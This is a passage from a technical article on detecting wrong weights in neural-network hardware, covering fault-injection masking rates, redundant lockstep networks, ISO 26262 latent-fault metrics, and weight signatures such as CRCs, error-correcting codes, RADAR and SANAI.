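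Saxena does not specify the network, its number format, or the number of faults and images tested, so this result is hard to compare with others. Fewer than 40% of the faults were masked, whichever share belongs to which outcome. At least half would have been masked in a fault list like that of Ruospo and colleagues, so NVIDIA must have injected a different mix of faults. The number of images also matters, because each image gives a fault another chance to affect the output.

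### Faults in registers and control logic

Other well-known results concern hardware that weights only pass through on their way to the multipliers. Tyagi and colleagues injected more than 2 million faults per network into a detailed simulation of the Ethos-U55, all in the chip's registers and logic. They ran two image classifiers, with 1.1 million and 11.2 million weights, and a speech recogniser with 23 million.

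The paper's main result is that silent data corruptions occur at a rate of at least 0.1 × 10^-15 per inference in every version of the chip, too often for the strictest car-safety level. This rate is the tiny chance that a particle flips a bit during an inference, multiplied by the chance that the flip changes the answer, so it doesn't measure how often flips are masked. It can be very low because flips are rare, even if many of those that occur change the answer.

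The study also found that the most vulnerable part of the chip was the unit that directs the flow of data to the multipliers, followed by the weight decoder. The unit that applies activation functions takes up almost the same area as the data-flow unit but caused far fewer wrong answers, because the activation function often removes the error. Faults in the clock circuit caused only crashes, which are easier to notice than wrong answers.

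Jonckers and colleagues injected flips into registers that hold weights, in simulated grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 multipliers. They counted any change in the chip's 8-bit output as an effect, which is a much stricter criterion than a change of label. But they fed the grids random numbers instead of data from a real network. The activations followed a bell curve, so very few were zero, and the masking must have come almost entirely from rounding and ReLU. In a real network with many zero activations, more of the weight flips would have stayed hidden.

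In a 2025 retrospective on their study, Li and colleagues collected later estimates of how often a transient hardware error reaches the output of an image network. The estimates range from about 0.09%, for a network that steers a car, to 1.6%, for NiN in FP32. They conclude that such networks are naturally very resilient, but stress that a single error can still cause a safety violation. Most of these experiments changed an activation once, and the error was gone by the next input. A wrong stored weight remains in place, so it can cause harm on any later inference.

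### Why there is no single masking rate

Each of these masking rates is measured on one network, over a set of faults and a set of inputs. It is the fraction of fault-input pairs in which the fault has no counted effect. Changing the network, the faults or the inputs can change the rate.

In the table above, the label changed in 3% of runs for AlexNet and 66% for ConvNet, although both were tested with the same simulated hardware, number format and definition of an effect. Ruospo and colleagues warn that results do not carry over from one network to another, and that even updating a network's weights could change its measured reliability.

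The effect of a bit flip also depends on how much it changes the value. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one with 10 bits after the binary point and one with 26. Bit 30, counting from zero, is worth about a million in the first format and 16 in the second. In CaffeNet, flipping that bit of a value in the arithmetic circuits changed the label 26.65% of the time in the first format and 0.22% of the time in the second.

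The rate of unsafe faults can depend on the input, even within a small test set. Ruospo and colleagues tested Tiny YOLO on seven photographs, one of which shows several overlapping horses. That photograph produced more unsafe faults than the others in every layer, with an increase of 10% in the first layer. The faulty network reported one sheep. The researchers tested enough faults to estimate each layer's rate to within one percentage point, but that margin covers only the choice of faults, so seven other photographs could have given noticeably different rates.

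If a network uses a weight once per input, a finite fault in that weight is masked at least as often as the activation it multiplies is zero. In the sparse language models of Cetin and colleagues, a finite fault in a randomly chosen weight that multiplies one of the targeted activations would, on average, have no effect on more than 99% of tokens. That rate would not apply to a model with SiLU.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the masking rate also depends on how often the router selects the faulty expert. If the router selects that expert for 1 token in 1,000, independently of the other tokens, about 82% of 200-token texts will never use it. A masking rate measured on mathematics questions may not hold for code, because the router can send code to different experts.

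The average masking rate also doesn't show how the masked cases are distributed across faults. Suppose that 100 faults are tested on 100 inputs each, and the masking rate is 90%. If 90 of the faults never change the output and the other ten always change it, running more inputs from the same source finds nothing new. If each fault instead changes the output on a different, random tenth of the inputs, a few dozen inputs will expose nearly all the faults. A long run of correct outputs is therefore much better evidence of fault-free weights in the second case than in the first.

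### What counts as an effect

Counting only label changes always gives a masking rate at least as high as counting any changed output bit, because every fault that changes the label also changes the scores, but a fault can change the scores alone.

Li and colleagues measured this gap for flips in the arithmetic registers, with AlexNet running in FP16. They compared the values at the end of the last layer bit by bit. Depending on which of the five convolutional layers the flip hit, between 1.63% and 19.38% of the flips had changed something by then. Only 5.5% of these errors went on to change the final ranking. If each layer counts equally, about 92% of the flips were masked under the strict definition and about 99.5% under the looser one. (The paper's text gives 84.36% for the strict definition, which does not match its own layer figures.)

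Definitions based on scores can also give different rates of effects. ConvNet has only ten classes, so a label that wrongly moved into first place had usually been in the top five already, and counting only labels from outside the top five gave a low rate. Counting every change of more than 10% in the confidence score gave a high rate, because the scores of such a small network shift easily.

Accuracy over a whole test set is an even looser measure, because it stays the same if a fault makes the network misread one image and correctly read another that it used to get wrong, even though two labels have changed. Tyagi and colleagues consider it an open question what should count as a silent data corruption in language models. Two differently worded answers can both be right, so comparing the exact text will flag faults that a benchmark score misses.

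Li and colleagues treat the gap as a drawback of comparing exact values, because a checker would flag errors that never affect the answer. That is reasonable for a passing error, which will be gone before the next input. But if a stored weight is wrong, a changed bit is useful even when the label stays the same, because it reveals the fault before it does any harm.

### When a fault surfaces

A very small change to a model's weights can do great damage if it affects the right ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (March 2026), Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts language model, on 50 questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The undamaged model answered 78% correctly. After they flipped the sign bits of two weights, in two different experts, it answered none correctly. They had chosen those weights to do as much damage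 as possible, so this result does not show what a typical fault would do.

Random sign flips did far less damage. Flipping 27 random signs in the same part of the model lowered accuracy from 78% to 70%, a loss of four questions out of 50. After 100 random sign flips each, two other language models fell from 86% to 80% accuracy and from 94% to 92%. Across 48 image classifiers, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. Some of those flips surely changed individual outputs, but accuracy doesn't show how many.

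A single random flip in the top exponent bit cut the Qwen model's accuracy to 6%. In a 16-bit format, one random flip in 16 hits that bit. In Galil and colleagues' results, most accidental flips therefore do little, but a minority can ruin the model even when no one has chosen which weight to hit.

Damage inside one or two experts can spoil a whole answer, even though each token uses only a few experts. Galil and colleagues favour the explanation that the error spreads from token to token through attention, the step in which each token draws on information from earlier ones. In one test with a flipped exponent bit, the damaged expert ran while the model was reading the question but not while it wrote the first several tokens of its answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. A record of the experts used for the answer alone would not have included the damaged one.

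*Not All Errors Are Equal* supports this account with tests of three language models on 13 kinds of task, which kept weight faults separate from computation faults. The tests imitated a memory fault by changing a weight just before the model used it. Across the study, faults did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later. The model stores what it has computed from the prompt and reuses it for every later token, so an early error can affect the entire answer. A wrong weight in memory is present from the start, so it can do damage at the most sensitive stage.

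The same study found that mixture-of-experts models can partly correct errors, which seems to conflict with the collapse of the Qwen model. The results probably differ because the faults were different. When one expert has a modest random error, the others can outweigh it, but Galil and colleagues picked weights whose errors the rest of the model could not compensate for.

Some of these failures are obvious to anyone reading the answers, as when the damaged Qwen model repeated the same sentence over and over. Others look like ordinary mistakes. After one selected sign flip, an image network still traced a dog's outline accurately but mislabeled the dog. Li and colleagues describe a simulated fault that made a classifier label a truck as a bird.

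Large errors are also easier to detect automatically. When Li and colleagues injected faults into AlexNet running in FP16, 80% of the wrong activations that led to a changed label were outside the normal range for their layer, compared with only 9.67% of those that did not change the label. A check on the size of activations would therefore catch many of the faults that are already causing wrong answers but miss most of those that have not yet caused any.

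## What does agreement between two redundant networks prove?

Dual redundancy can catch hardware errors without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. The system sends the same input to two copies of a network, and a checker compares their answers. If the answers match, the system uses them, and if they differ, the checker raises an alarm.

A mismatch shows that something went wrong but not which copy is at fault, so the system has to stop, restart or repeat the calculation. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) describes the usual response of lockstep processors, which run the same machine code within about two clock cycles of each other in products such as anti-lock brakes. When the checker finds an error, the system generally resets, because designers assume that radiation caused the error and that a restart will clear it.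 But a wrong weight can survive a restart if the system loads the same wrong value again.

A single processor can provide redundancy by running the network twice in a row, which takes at least twice as long. If both runs read their weights from the same memory, a wrong weight affects both in the same way.

### Separate and shared weights

A match proves much less if the two copies share their weights. If a bit flip turns the 3 into 67 in the earlier neuron with the weights (2, 3, −1), both copies use the 67 and their outputs still match.

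| Input | Correct output | Separate stores, one faulty | One shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 1) | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 and 74 | 74 and 74 |

With separate stores, the fault stays hidden on the first input and triggers the alarm on the second. With a shared store, both copies use 67, so their answers to the second input match and the system accepts a wrong result. No input can reveal the fault in this design, because two working processors given the same numbers compute the same answer.

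Comparing more often does not solve this problem. Doran and Veljanovska propose repeating each multiplication in selected parts of a network and comparing the two products before continuing. This catches a temporary error in a multiplier almost immediately. But if both multiplications use the same wrong weight, the two products will match.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, calls it a "common cause failure" when a single event or root cause makes two or more parts fail. One of its examples is a pair of lockstep processors, which must both fail in exactly the same way for the failure to go undetected. That is unlikely if their defects are independent. But if two redundant networks share a wrong weight, they make the same error whenever that weight changes the output, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it.

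Separate stores help only if their faults arise independently. If each store holds a million 8-bit weights and one random bit flips in each, the chance that the same bit flips in both is one in eight million. But two stores loaded from the same damaged file contain the same wrong weights from the start. A bug in the program that quantizes the weights would have the same effect. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that basic redundancy cannot prevent such systematic failures, because both copies behave in the same faulty way.

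### Two lockstep designs from Zurich

*Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to build a system with redundant networks. The first uses two graphics-processor modules, each with its own memory and power supply. The modules run at their own pace, an arrangement called loose coupling, so the checker that compares their answers needs a signal when both are ready. An ordinary processor in each module passes the inputs to the graphics processor and the results to the checker, so the ordinary processor must be dependable too.

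The second design places two network cores on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits designers can configure after manufacture. Both cores run at the same clock rate and receive the same data at the same time, so their results should be ready together. This also lets a checker compare what the cores fetch as well as what they output. The cores can take their data from one source or several. A single source helps keep them in step, but if it also supplies the weights, both cores will receive any wrong weight it contains.

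The Zurich researchers measured only timing. They ran an object-detection network on 500 images, 100 times each, on two graphics boards of the same model. The boards showed different patterns of running times and different outliers. The researchers attributed the outliers to CPU scheduling but could not explain why the patterns differed. On the FPGA they timed a single core, because the lockstep circuit was unfinished. They injected no faults, so the experiment gives no detection rate for either design.

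### Safe-NEureka and its shared weights

Researchers tested the satellite accelerator *Safe-NEureka* in a large fault-injection experiment. Its designers split a 4 × 4 grid of processing units in half. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of the input. In redundancy mode, they do the same work, and a checker compares their outputs bit by bit before the accelerator writes anything to memory.

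One half runs a clock cycle behind the other, so a disturbance that hits both at once affects them at different points in the calculation. If the outputs differ, the accelerator discards them and recomputes that part of the layer until they match. Each recomputation takes 330 clock cycles for a 3 × 3 convolution with up to 32 input channels, or less than a millionth of a second at the chip's design speed. This works for a temporary error, but a permanently broken multiplier could keep causing mismatches, and Doran and Veljanovska note that there are few ways to break out of such a loop.

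The designers simulated the accelerator's circuits and injected 100,000 faults per scenario, one in each run. Each fault either flipped a stored bit or disturbed a logic signal for one cycle. In the original, unprotected accelerator, between 6.50% and 7.60% of the faults led to a wrong result in memory. In redundancy mode, the rate was about 0.20% to 0.25%, and the accelerator corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting circuits or the error-correcting logic.

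Comparing the two halves accounts for only part of this improvement, because the original accelerator also lacks *Safe-NEureka*'s error-correcting codes and tripled controller. The experiment does not show how much each protection contributed.

The designers also did not test wrong weights in memory, because they injected faults only into the accelerator. In both modes, a single stream of weights goes to every processing unit. If that stream contains a wrong weight, both halves use it and their outputs agree. The only protection against this is the error-correcting code, which can repair one flipped bit in each 32-bit word and detect two, but cannot detect a weight that was already wrong when it reached the memory.

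Separate weight stores would need more memory, and duplication is already expensive. The patent application *Fault Detection in Neural Networks* (2022) estimates that duplicating all the hardware generally more than doubles the cost of a chip function. *Safe-NEureka* reuses existing units, so its protections add only 15% to the area. However, redundancy mode cuts throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53% on a typical convolutional layer.

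The patent application proposes to save time by duplicating the computations of only some layers. But if an error arises in a layer that runs once, both copies of the next duplicated layer receive the same wrong activations. Their outputs then match but are wrong, even if the copies have separate weights.

### How many matches does it take?

Suppose that the two copies have separate stores, one of which contains a wrong weight. Let p be the probability that a random input exposes the fault, meaning that it makes the answers differ in a way that the checker detects. The fault then survives one comparison with probability 1 − p, and it survives n independent comparisons with probability

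(1 − p)^n

To detect the fault with 99% probability, the system needs about 4.6/p comparisons when p is small.

| Chance that an input exposes the fault | Chance of surviving 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 46,000 |
| 0 | 100% | impossible |

A fault that one input in a thousand exposes has a 37% chance of remaining hidden after a thousand inputs. A thousand matches are good evidence only against faults that show up more often. If at least three inputs in a thousand exposed the fault, the checker would have had at least a 95% chance of raising an alarm.

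The probability that the weights are correct depends partly on how common faults were to begin with. Suppose that 1% of devices have a wrong weight, which each comparison has a 0.001 chance of detecting, and the rest have no faults. Among devices that pass 1,000 independent comparisons, about 0.37% still have the fault. If the chance of detection is one in a million instead, the share stays at almost exactly 1%.

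The probability p that a comparison reveals a fault depends on the checker as well as the network. If the checker compares only labels, and one score error in twenty changes the label, a fault with p = 0.001 for scores has p = 0.00005 for labels. Detecting it with 99% probability then takes about 92,000 comparisons instead of 4,603.

A checker that tolerates small differences also misses some errors. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors fail but their readings differ by less than 5 °C, the system does not react. Two networks on different hardware may need a similar tolerance, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Such a tolerance hides any weight error that changes the output by less than the permitted amount.

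### When the inputs are too similar

The formula assumes that each input gives the fault an independent chance to appear, but most pictures from a car's camera look much like the one before. At 30 frames per second, the camera takes 1,000 pictures in 33 seconds.

Suppose the pictures come in runs of 100, so similar that either every picture in a run exposes the fault or none does. A thousand pictures then count as only ten independent comparisons. If a run exposes the fault with probability 0.001, the fault has a 99% chance of going undetected in all ten. Detecting it with 99% probability takes about 460,000 pictures, or more than four hours of video. If the pictures were independent, it would take about two and a half minutes.

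More driving does not always help expose a fault. A wrong weight might multiply zero on every dark road but affect one daytime picture in 500. If the car drives equally often by day and by night, p averages 0.001, and a thousand pictures drawn independently from both would miss the fault 37% of the time. But if all thousand come from one randomly chosen drive, the chance of missing it is 100% at night and about 14% by day, which averages to 57%. A car that drives only at night would never expose the fault, even after millions of matches.

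In general, the survival probability is the average of (1 − p)^n over the different conditions, which is never smaller than the value calculated from the average p. Treating similar inputs as independent therefore makes a run of matches look more convincing than it is. A second copy of the network adds no variety, because it receives the same inputs as the first.

### Is a fault with no effect harmless?

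A wrong weight does no harm if it never changes the output. For example, a finite error in a weight that multiplies a dead neuron's output is harmless, at least until someone changes the network. But we cannot tell from a run of matches whether a fault is of this kind or changes the output only on unusual inputs.

Engineers who test car chips have to make similar judgements. In *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, Likhopoy, Park and colleagues describe tests of a neural-network accelerator that Samsung designed to process video in cars. They held individual signals at 0 or 1 while the chip ran a test program, then checked whether the fault changed any monitored output and whether a safety mechanism raised an alarm. If neither happened, an engineer had to decide whether the fault was safe or the tests needed another program.

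In one case, a signal was stuck at 1, but the test program only used it when it should have been 1 anyway. In another, the program never read the faulty memory cells. Likhopoy and colleagues say such faults can count as safe, but in both cases the evidence comes from one test program. A different program might need the signal to be 0, or might read the faulty cells.

Likhopoy and colleagues are more cautious about parts of the chip that the current software does not use. Engineers could leave these parts out of the assessment if the parts were certain to stay inactive, but software developers generally do not promise that, because a later use of the chip may activate them again. The researchers therefore recommend tests that exercise more functions than the real software does. The same caution applies to a weight whose input is zero on a dark road but nonzero in a sunlit town.

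The objection is stronger when the copies have separate weights. The fault can then stay hidden only while it has no effect that the checker can detect. When an input exposes it, the checker raises an alarm before the system uses the wrong answer. The alarm interrupts the system, which may happen at a bad moment. If the copies share weights, the checker raises no alarm and the system uses the wrong answer.

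Even with separate weights, this protection depends on the rest of the system still working. If a defect makes the checker report a match every time, nobody notices, since the answers have always matched. When the wrong weight later makes the outputs differ on a new input, the checker still reports a match. The hidden fault can also become dangerous if the healthy copy breaks down. Doran and Veljanovska point out that a system with two independent units can continue in a reduced mode after one fails. If the remaining unit has the wrong weight, there is no second output to check its answers against.

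The longer the first fault stays hidden, the more likely a second one is to occur. A checker with a failure rate of 1,000 FIT fails once in a million hours on average, so its chance of failing is one in a million in any given hour and about 0.9% over a year.

Hidden faults can also build up in memory. *Safe-NEureka*'s 128-kilobyte memory has 32,768 words, each with 32 data bits and 7 check bits. The error-correcting code fixes a single flipped bit before the data reaches the accelerator, but it can't repair a word with two flips. *Safe-NEureka*'s designers cite up to 0.01 flips per bit per day in high orbit during extreme solar storms. At that rate, if flips are independent and nothing corrects the stored words, about 1,900 words will have at least two flips after one day. *Safe-NEureka* therefore has circuits that periodically correct the memory. If they went through every word once a minute,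 only about two words a day would get a second flip before the first was corrected.

### What ISO 26262 means by a latent fault

The car-safety standard builds this concern about a second fault into its definition of a latent fault. Microchip, a chip maker, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and no driver notices within a set time. A multiple-point fault leads to danger only in combination with other independent faults. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes the typical pair as one fault in a part that matters for safety and another in the mechanism meant to protect it.

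*Latent fault* also has a broader, general meaning. The 1999 entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers any failure that remains undetected during normal operation, without requiring a second fault or setting a time limit. A wrong weight that has not yet changed any compared output is latent in this sense, but ISO 26262 may classify it differently.

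Suppose a wrong output from the network could cause a crash. In a single network with no checker, a wrong weight can cause the crash by itself, so it is a single-point fault even if it has been hidden for years. In two copies that share weights, a wrong weight can still cause the crash by itself because the checker does not cover it, and the standard calls this a residual fault. If the copies have separate weights, a wrong weight can cause the crash only if something else also fails, such as the checker. It is then a multiple-point fault, and it becomes latent if nobody detects it in time.

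A fault's classification determines which of the standard's metrics it counts against. The single-point fault metric covers single-point and residual faults. The standard's safety levels run from A to D, the strictest, and Likhopoy and colleagues list the metric's targets as at least 90% for level B, 97% for level C and 99% for level D. A chip maker that duplicates the processors but shares the weights between them must therefore count dangerous weight faults under this metric, unless another mechanism, such as an error-correcting code, detects them.

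The latent-fault metric covers what is left. It is

1 − (failure rate of latent faults) / (failure rate of all faults except single-point and residual ones)

*SG- Safety Goal*, a blog glossary of the standard's terms, explains that a multiple-point fault counts fully against this metric if nothing detects it. If a safety mechanism detects some of these faults, only the rest count. Suppose a chip's faults, excluding single-point and residual faults, have a total failure rate of 100 FIT. Safety mechanisms detect 60 FIT in time, 10 FIT are safe, and the remaining 30 FIT are latent, so the metric is 70%.

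When two copies of a network store their weights separately, the share of weight faults that output comparison detects depends on which inputs arrive within the set detection time. For example, a fault that affects the outputs only for daytime inputs counts as latent if that time runs out during the night. Checking a signature of the stored weights would not depend on the inputs in this way.

The metric also depends on which faults engineers classify as safe, because safe faults count toward the total but not as latent. If the engineers in this example reclassified 20 of the 30 FIT as safe, the metric would rise from 70% to 90% without any change to the chip.

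## How does a signature of the stored weights find a fault that no input has exercised?

A signature check reads the weights directly from memory, so it does not depend on an input exercising them. While the weights are still correct, a program computes a short value from all their bits and stores it somewhere safe. Later it recomputes the value from the weights in memory and compares the two. If they differ, either the weights or the stored signature has changed.

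This check needs no input, so it reads the 67 in neuron 1 of the earlier example even when that weight multiplies a zero. It can also find a wrong weight that multiplies a dead neuron's output, or one in an expert that the router never selects.

However, a signature check can miss some faults. The signature is much shorter than the weights, so many different sets of weights must share each value. If a fault turns the correct weights into another set with the same signature, the check passes, which engineers call aliasing. If the damage is so great that the data become random, a k-bit signature misses it with probability 2^(−k), which is one in four for 2 bits and about one in four billion for 32.

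Most faults flip only a few bits, so it is more useful to know which small changes a signature always detects. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) defines as the smallest number of flipped bits that can escape detection. For example, a signature with a distance of 3 detects every change of one or two bits but misses at least one change of three.

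### Parity and sums

The simplest signature is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. One flip changes the parity, and a second flip changes it back. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) tested a scheme that stores one parity bit for each 8-bit weight and sets the weight to zero if its parity is wrong. This takes 12.5% more memory and misses any even number of flips within one weight. A single parity bit for a whole layer takes almost no memory, but any two flips in the layer cancel.

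A signature can be the sum of the weights. For neuron 1, the sum is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. When the 3 becomes 67, the sum becomes 68 and the check detects the fault. If bit 6 of the third weight also flips, −1 becomes −65 and the sum is 2 + 67 − 65 = 4 again, so the check passes even though two weights are wrong.

The same pair of faults also cancelled in the neuron's output for the input (4, 1, 1). A plain sum of the weights is what the neuron would compute for the input (1, 1, 1), so errors in several weights can cancel in the sum, as they can in an output. But the sum multiplies every weight by 1, so it always detects a single flip.

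Two bit flips cancel in a sum of the weights if they have the same place value, occur in different weights and go in opposite directions. If half of the stored bits are 1s, this happens for about one random pair in 16. A signature that keeps only the lowest eight bits of the sum also misses any two flips in the top bits of different weights. The top bit of a weight is worth −128, so the two flips change the sum by −256, 0 or 256, none of which affects the lowest eight bits.

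A sum also ignores the order of the weights. The Fletcher checksum fixes this by adding up the running totals as well. For neuron 1, the running totals are 2, 5 and 4, which add up to 11. With both faults they are 2, 69 and 4, which add up to 75, so the second sum detects the pair that the first one missed. *An Improved Modular Addition Checksum Algorithm* (Koopman, 2023) describes a method that gets a similar effect with one running sum. It shifts the sum left before each addition, then reduces the result to a remainder. This method detects all two-bit faults in longer stretches of data than Fletcher's does.

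### Cyclic redundancy checks

A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern and keeps the remainder. The division replaces subtraction with XOR, which gives 1 only when two bits differ.

To compute a five-bit CRC of neuron 1's weights with the six-bit pattern 101001, the computer writes out the weights' 24 bits and adds five zeros at the end. It lines up the pattern with the leftmost 1 and XORs the pattern with the bits it covers, which removes that 1. It repeats this with the next remaining 1 until only the last five bits can be nonzero, and those five bits are the CRC.

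| Stored weights | One parity bit for all three | Sum | 5-bit CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, −1 | 1 | 4 | 00010 |
| 2, 67, −1 | 0 | 68 | 11001 |
| 2, 67, −65 | 1 | 4 | 10110 |

The CRC detects the pair because a flip's effect depends on its position. Flipping bit 6 of the second weight XORs the CRC with 11011, while flipping bit 6 of the third XORs it with 01111. With this pattern, the first 31 positions all have different effects, so no two flips among them can cancel. The three weights and their CRC take up 29 bits, so they fit within those positions.

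The CRC can still miss a fault that flips three bits. If bits 5, 3 and 0 of the first weight flip, the error equals the dividing pattern, 101001, so it leaves no remainder. The weight changes from 2 to 43, but the CRC stays at 00010. A plain sum would detect this fault, because it would change from 4 to 45.

CRCs are especially good at finding damage to neighbouring bits. A suitable CRC of r bits detects any set of flips that lies within r consecutive bits. A 32-bit CRC would therefore detect a broken driver circuit in an HBM3 memory that corrupted 32 bits together, as long as the check read those bits consecutively.

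According to *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), a CRC needs 13 bits to detect every two-bit fault in a group of 512 8-bit weights. Those bits add only 0.3% to the memory, but the CRC made inference about 10% slower in the paper's simulation of an image classifier on a small processor.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code has enough check bits to locate a flipped bit. In a Hamming code, each check bit records the parity of a different selection of data bits. When a data bit flips, only the checks that include it fail. Each bit belongs to a different combination of checks, so the combination that fails identifies the bit to flip back.

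The error-correcting code commonly used in computer memory corrects one flipped bit and detects two. According to Guan and colleagues, it usually adds eight check bits for every 64 data bits. Its Hamming distance is 4, so three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit. The hardware then changes a correct bit and reports that it has repaired the data.

Guan and colleagues found a way to store the check bits without extra memory. More than 99% of the weights in the 8-bit image networks they examined lie between −64 and 63. In such a weight, bit 6 always equals the sign bit, so it carries no information. They trained networks to keep the first seven of every eight weights in this range, and stored one check bit in bit 6 of each of those seven. When the hardware reads one of these weights, it copies the sign bit back into bit 6. If the weight 3 were one of the seven, the flip that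 turned it into 67 would hit a check bit, and the network would still receive a 3.

On small devices, decoding time can matter more than memory use. Gracia-Morán and colleagues added error-correcting codes in software to their robot's network and flipped between one and eight neighbouring bits. One or two flips caused no failures, except with an INT8 code that protects only the top four bits of each weight. Three or more flips still caused failures with every code. Protecting the weights increased the running time from 2.6 to between 13 and 14 milliseconds for the FP32 network, and from 2.9 to about 3.6 milliseconds for the INT8 network. Even the slowest version was fast enough, because the robot's motors take about 750 milliseconds to respond.

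### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 mixes the data repeatedly to produce 256 bits, and changing one input bit changes about half of them. The hash doesn't guarantee detection of any particular number of flipped bits, but the chance that an accidental change leaves it the same is about one in 10^77. No one has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which matters if someone alters the weights on purpose.

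| Signature | Smallest fault that can escape | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Parity bit for each 8-bit weight | two flips in one weight | 12.5% |
| Full sum of 512 weights | two opposite flips | 0.4% |
| 13-bit CRC of 512 weights | some sets of three flips | 0.3% |
| Error-correcting code, 8 bits for 64 | some sets of three flips, wrongly corrected | 12.5% |
| SHA-256 hash of all the weights | none known | 32 bytes |

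A hash is tiny, but checking it means reading every weight, which can be quick on a server. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that sends updated weights to the machines that run a 7-billion-parameter model. Verifying the hash of the 14-gigabyte model takes 0.8 seconds, while downloading the whole model takes 280 seconds. If the hashes differ, the machine discards its copy and rebuilds the model from an earlier trusted copy.

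A single hash of all the weights cannot show which weight is wrong. A separate hash for each layer identifies the damaged layer, so the system can reload only that layer. Hashing smaller groups of weights reduces the amount of data to reload but requires storing more signatures.

### RADAR, two bits for a group of weights

RADAR is an early attempt to make signatures fast enough to check during every inference. It protects 8-bit image classifiers against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits to flip. The attack selected 1,000 flips in each of two networks, and all of those in ResNet-20 and 913 of those in ResNet-18 were in a weight's top bit. RADAR's signature therefore concentrates on that bit.

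The program divides the weights of a layer into groups whose members are far apart in memory. For example, one group may contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on. This interleaving sends neighbouring weights to different groups, so a cluster of flips is less likely to cancel within one group. A secret 16-bit key then decides whether the program adds or subtracts each weight. From the total M, it keeps two bits:

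S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The correct signatures sit in on-chip memory, which the designers assume is safe. Each time the weights arrive from main memory, the processor recomputes the signatures before using them. If a signature is wrong, it sets the whole group to zero.

A top-bit flip changes M by 128, so any odd number of these flips changes S_B. Two flips that change M in the same direction change it by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, and four in the same direction change M by 512, so neither case changes S_A or S_B.

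RADAR is much weaker on other bits. If neuron 1 is treated as a group and all its weights are added, the correct total is 4 and the total after the flip in bit 6 is 68. Both are below 128, so the signature is 00 in each case and RADAR misses the fault. It also misses the cancelling pair. If the key instead subtracts the third weight, the correct total is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, the single fault gives 70, and the pair gives 134. RADAR then detects the pair but still misses the single fault.

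A flip in bit 6 moves the total past a multiple of 128 about half the time, and a flip in each lower bit does so half as often as one in the bit above it. If a particle is equally likely to hit any bit, the signature detects only about 25% of single flips. It detects the largest changes, which usually do the most damage, but misses many smaller ones. Li, Rakin and colleagues suggest a third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, to cover bit 6. It would detect the fault in neuron 1 and raise the share of random flips detected to about 37%.

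RADAR detected an average of about 9.6 of the attack's 10 bit flips in ResNet-18. Another test injected ten random top-bit flips into a layer of 512 weights in each of a million trials. With 32 weights in each group, the signatures missed all ten flips in about one trial in 100,000.

With groups of 512 weights, the signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 kilobytes and slowed inference by 1.8%. A 13-bit CRC took up 36.4 kilobytes. For ResNet-20, with groups of only eight weights, the signatures slowed inference by 5.3%.

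Setting a damaged group to zero keeps the system running but discards many correct weights. Ten selected bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%. After RADAR set the affected groups to zero, accuracy recovered to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and 66.33% with groups of 128. Reloading the group from a clean copy would restore full accuracy but takes longer.

### SANAI, check bits inside the weights

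Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, store check bits in the lowest bits of the weights instead of in separate memory, because small changes there hardly affect accuracy. They describe two hardware checkers that read the weights on their way from memory to the multipliers. They tested each on an image classifier with 140,384 8-bit weights, grouped into blocks of 16 consecutive weights.

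Design A computes 14 check bits from the top seven bits of each of the 16 weights, 112 data bits in total, and writes them into the lowest bits of 14 weights. The check bits come from a BCH code, a relative of the Hamming code that can handle more errors. This BCH code has a Hamming distance of 5, so it detects any one to four flips among the 126 bits it covers.

Design B derives one bit from each block of 16 weights. It adds or subtracts the weights according to a secret pattern, rounds the total to the nearest multiple of 64, and records whether the result is an even or odd multiple of 64. Before the network goes into use, a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the bits from many blocks form a valid BCH codeword. If a later flip in the stored weights changes one of these bits, the codeword is no longer valid.

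The researchers injected 8,774 single flips at each bit position, one for each block.

| Flipped bit | Design A detects | Design B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 1.4% |

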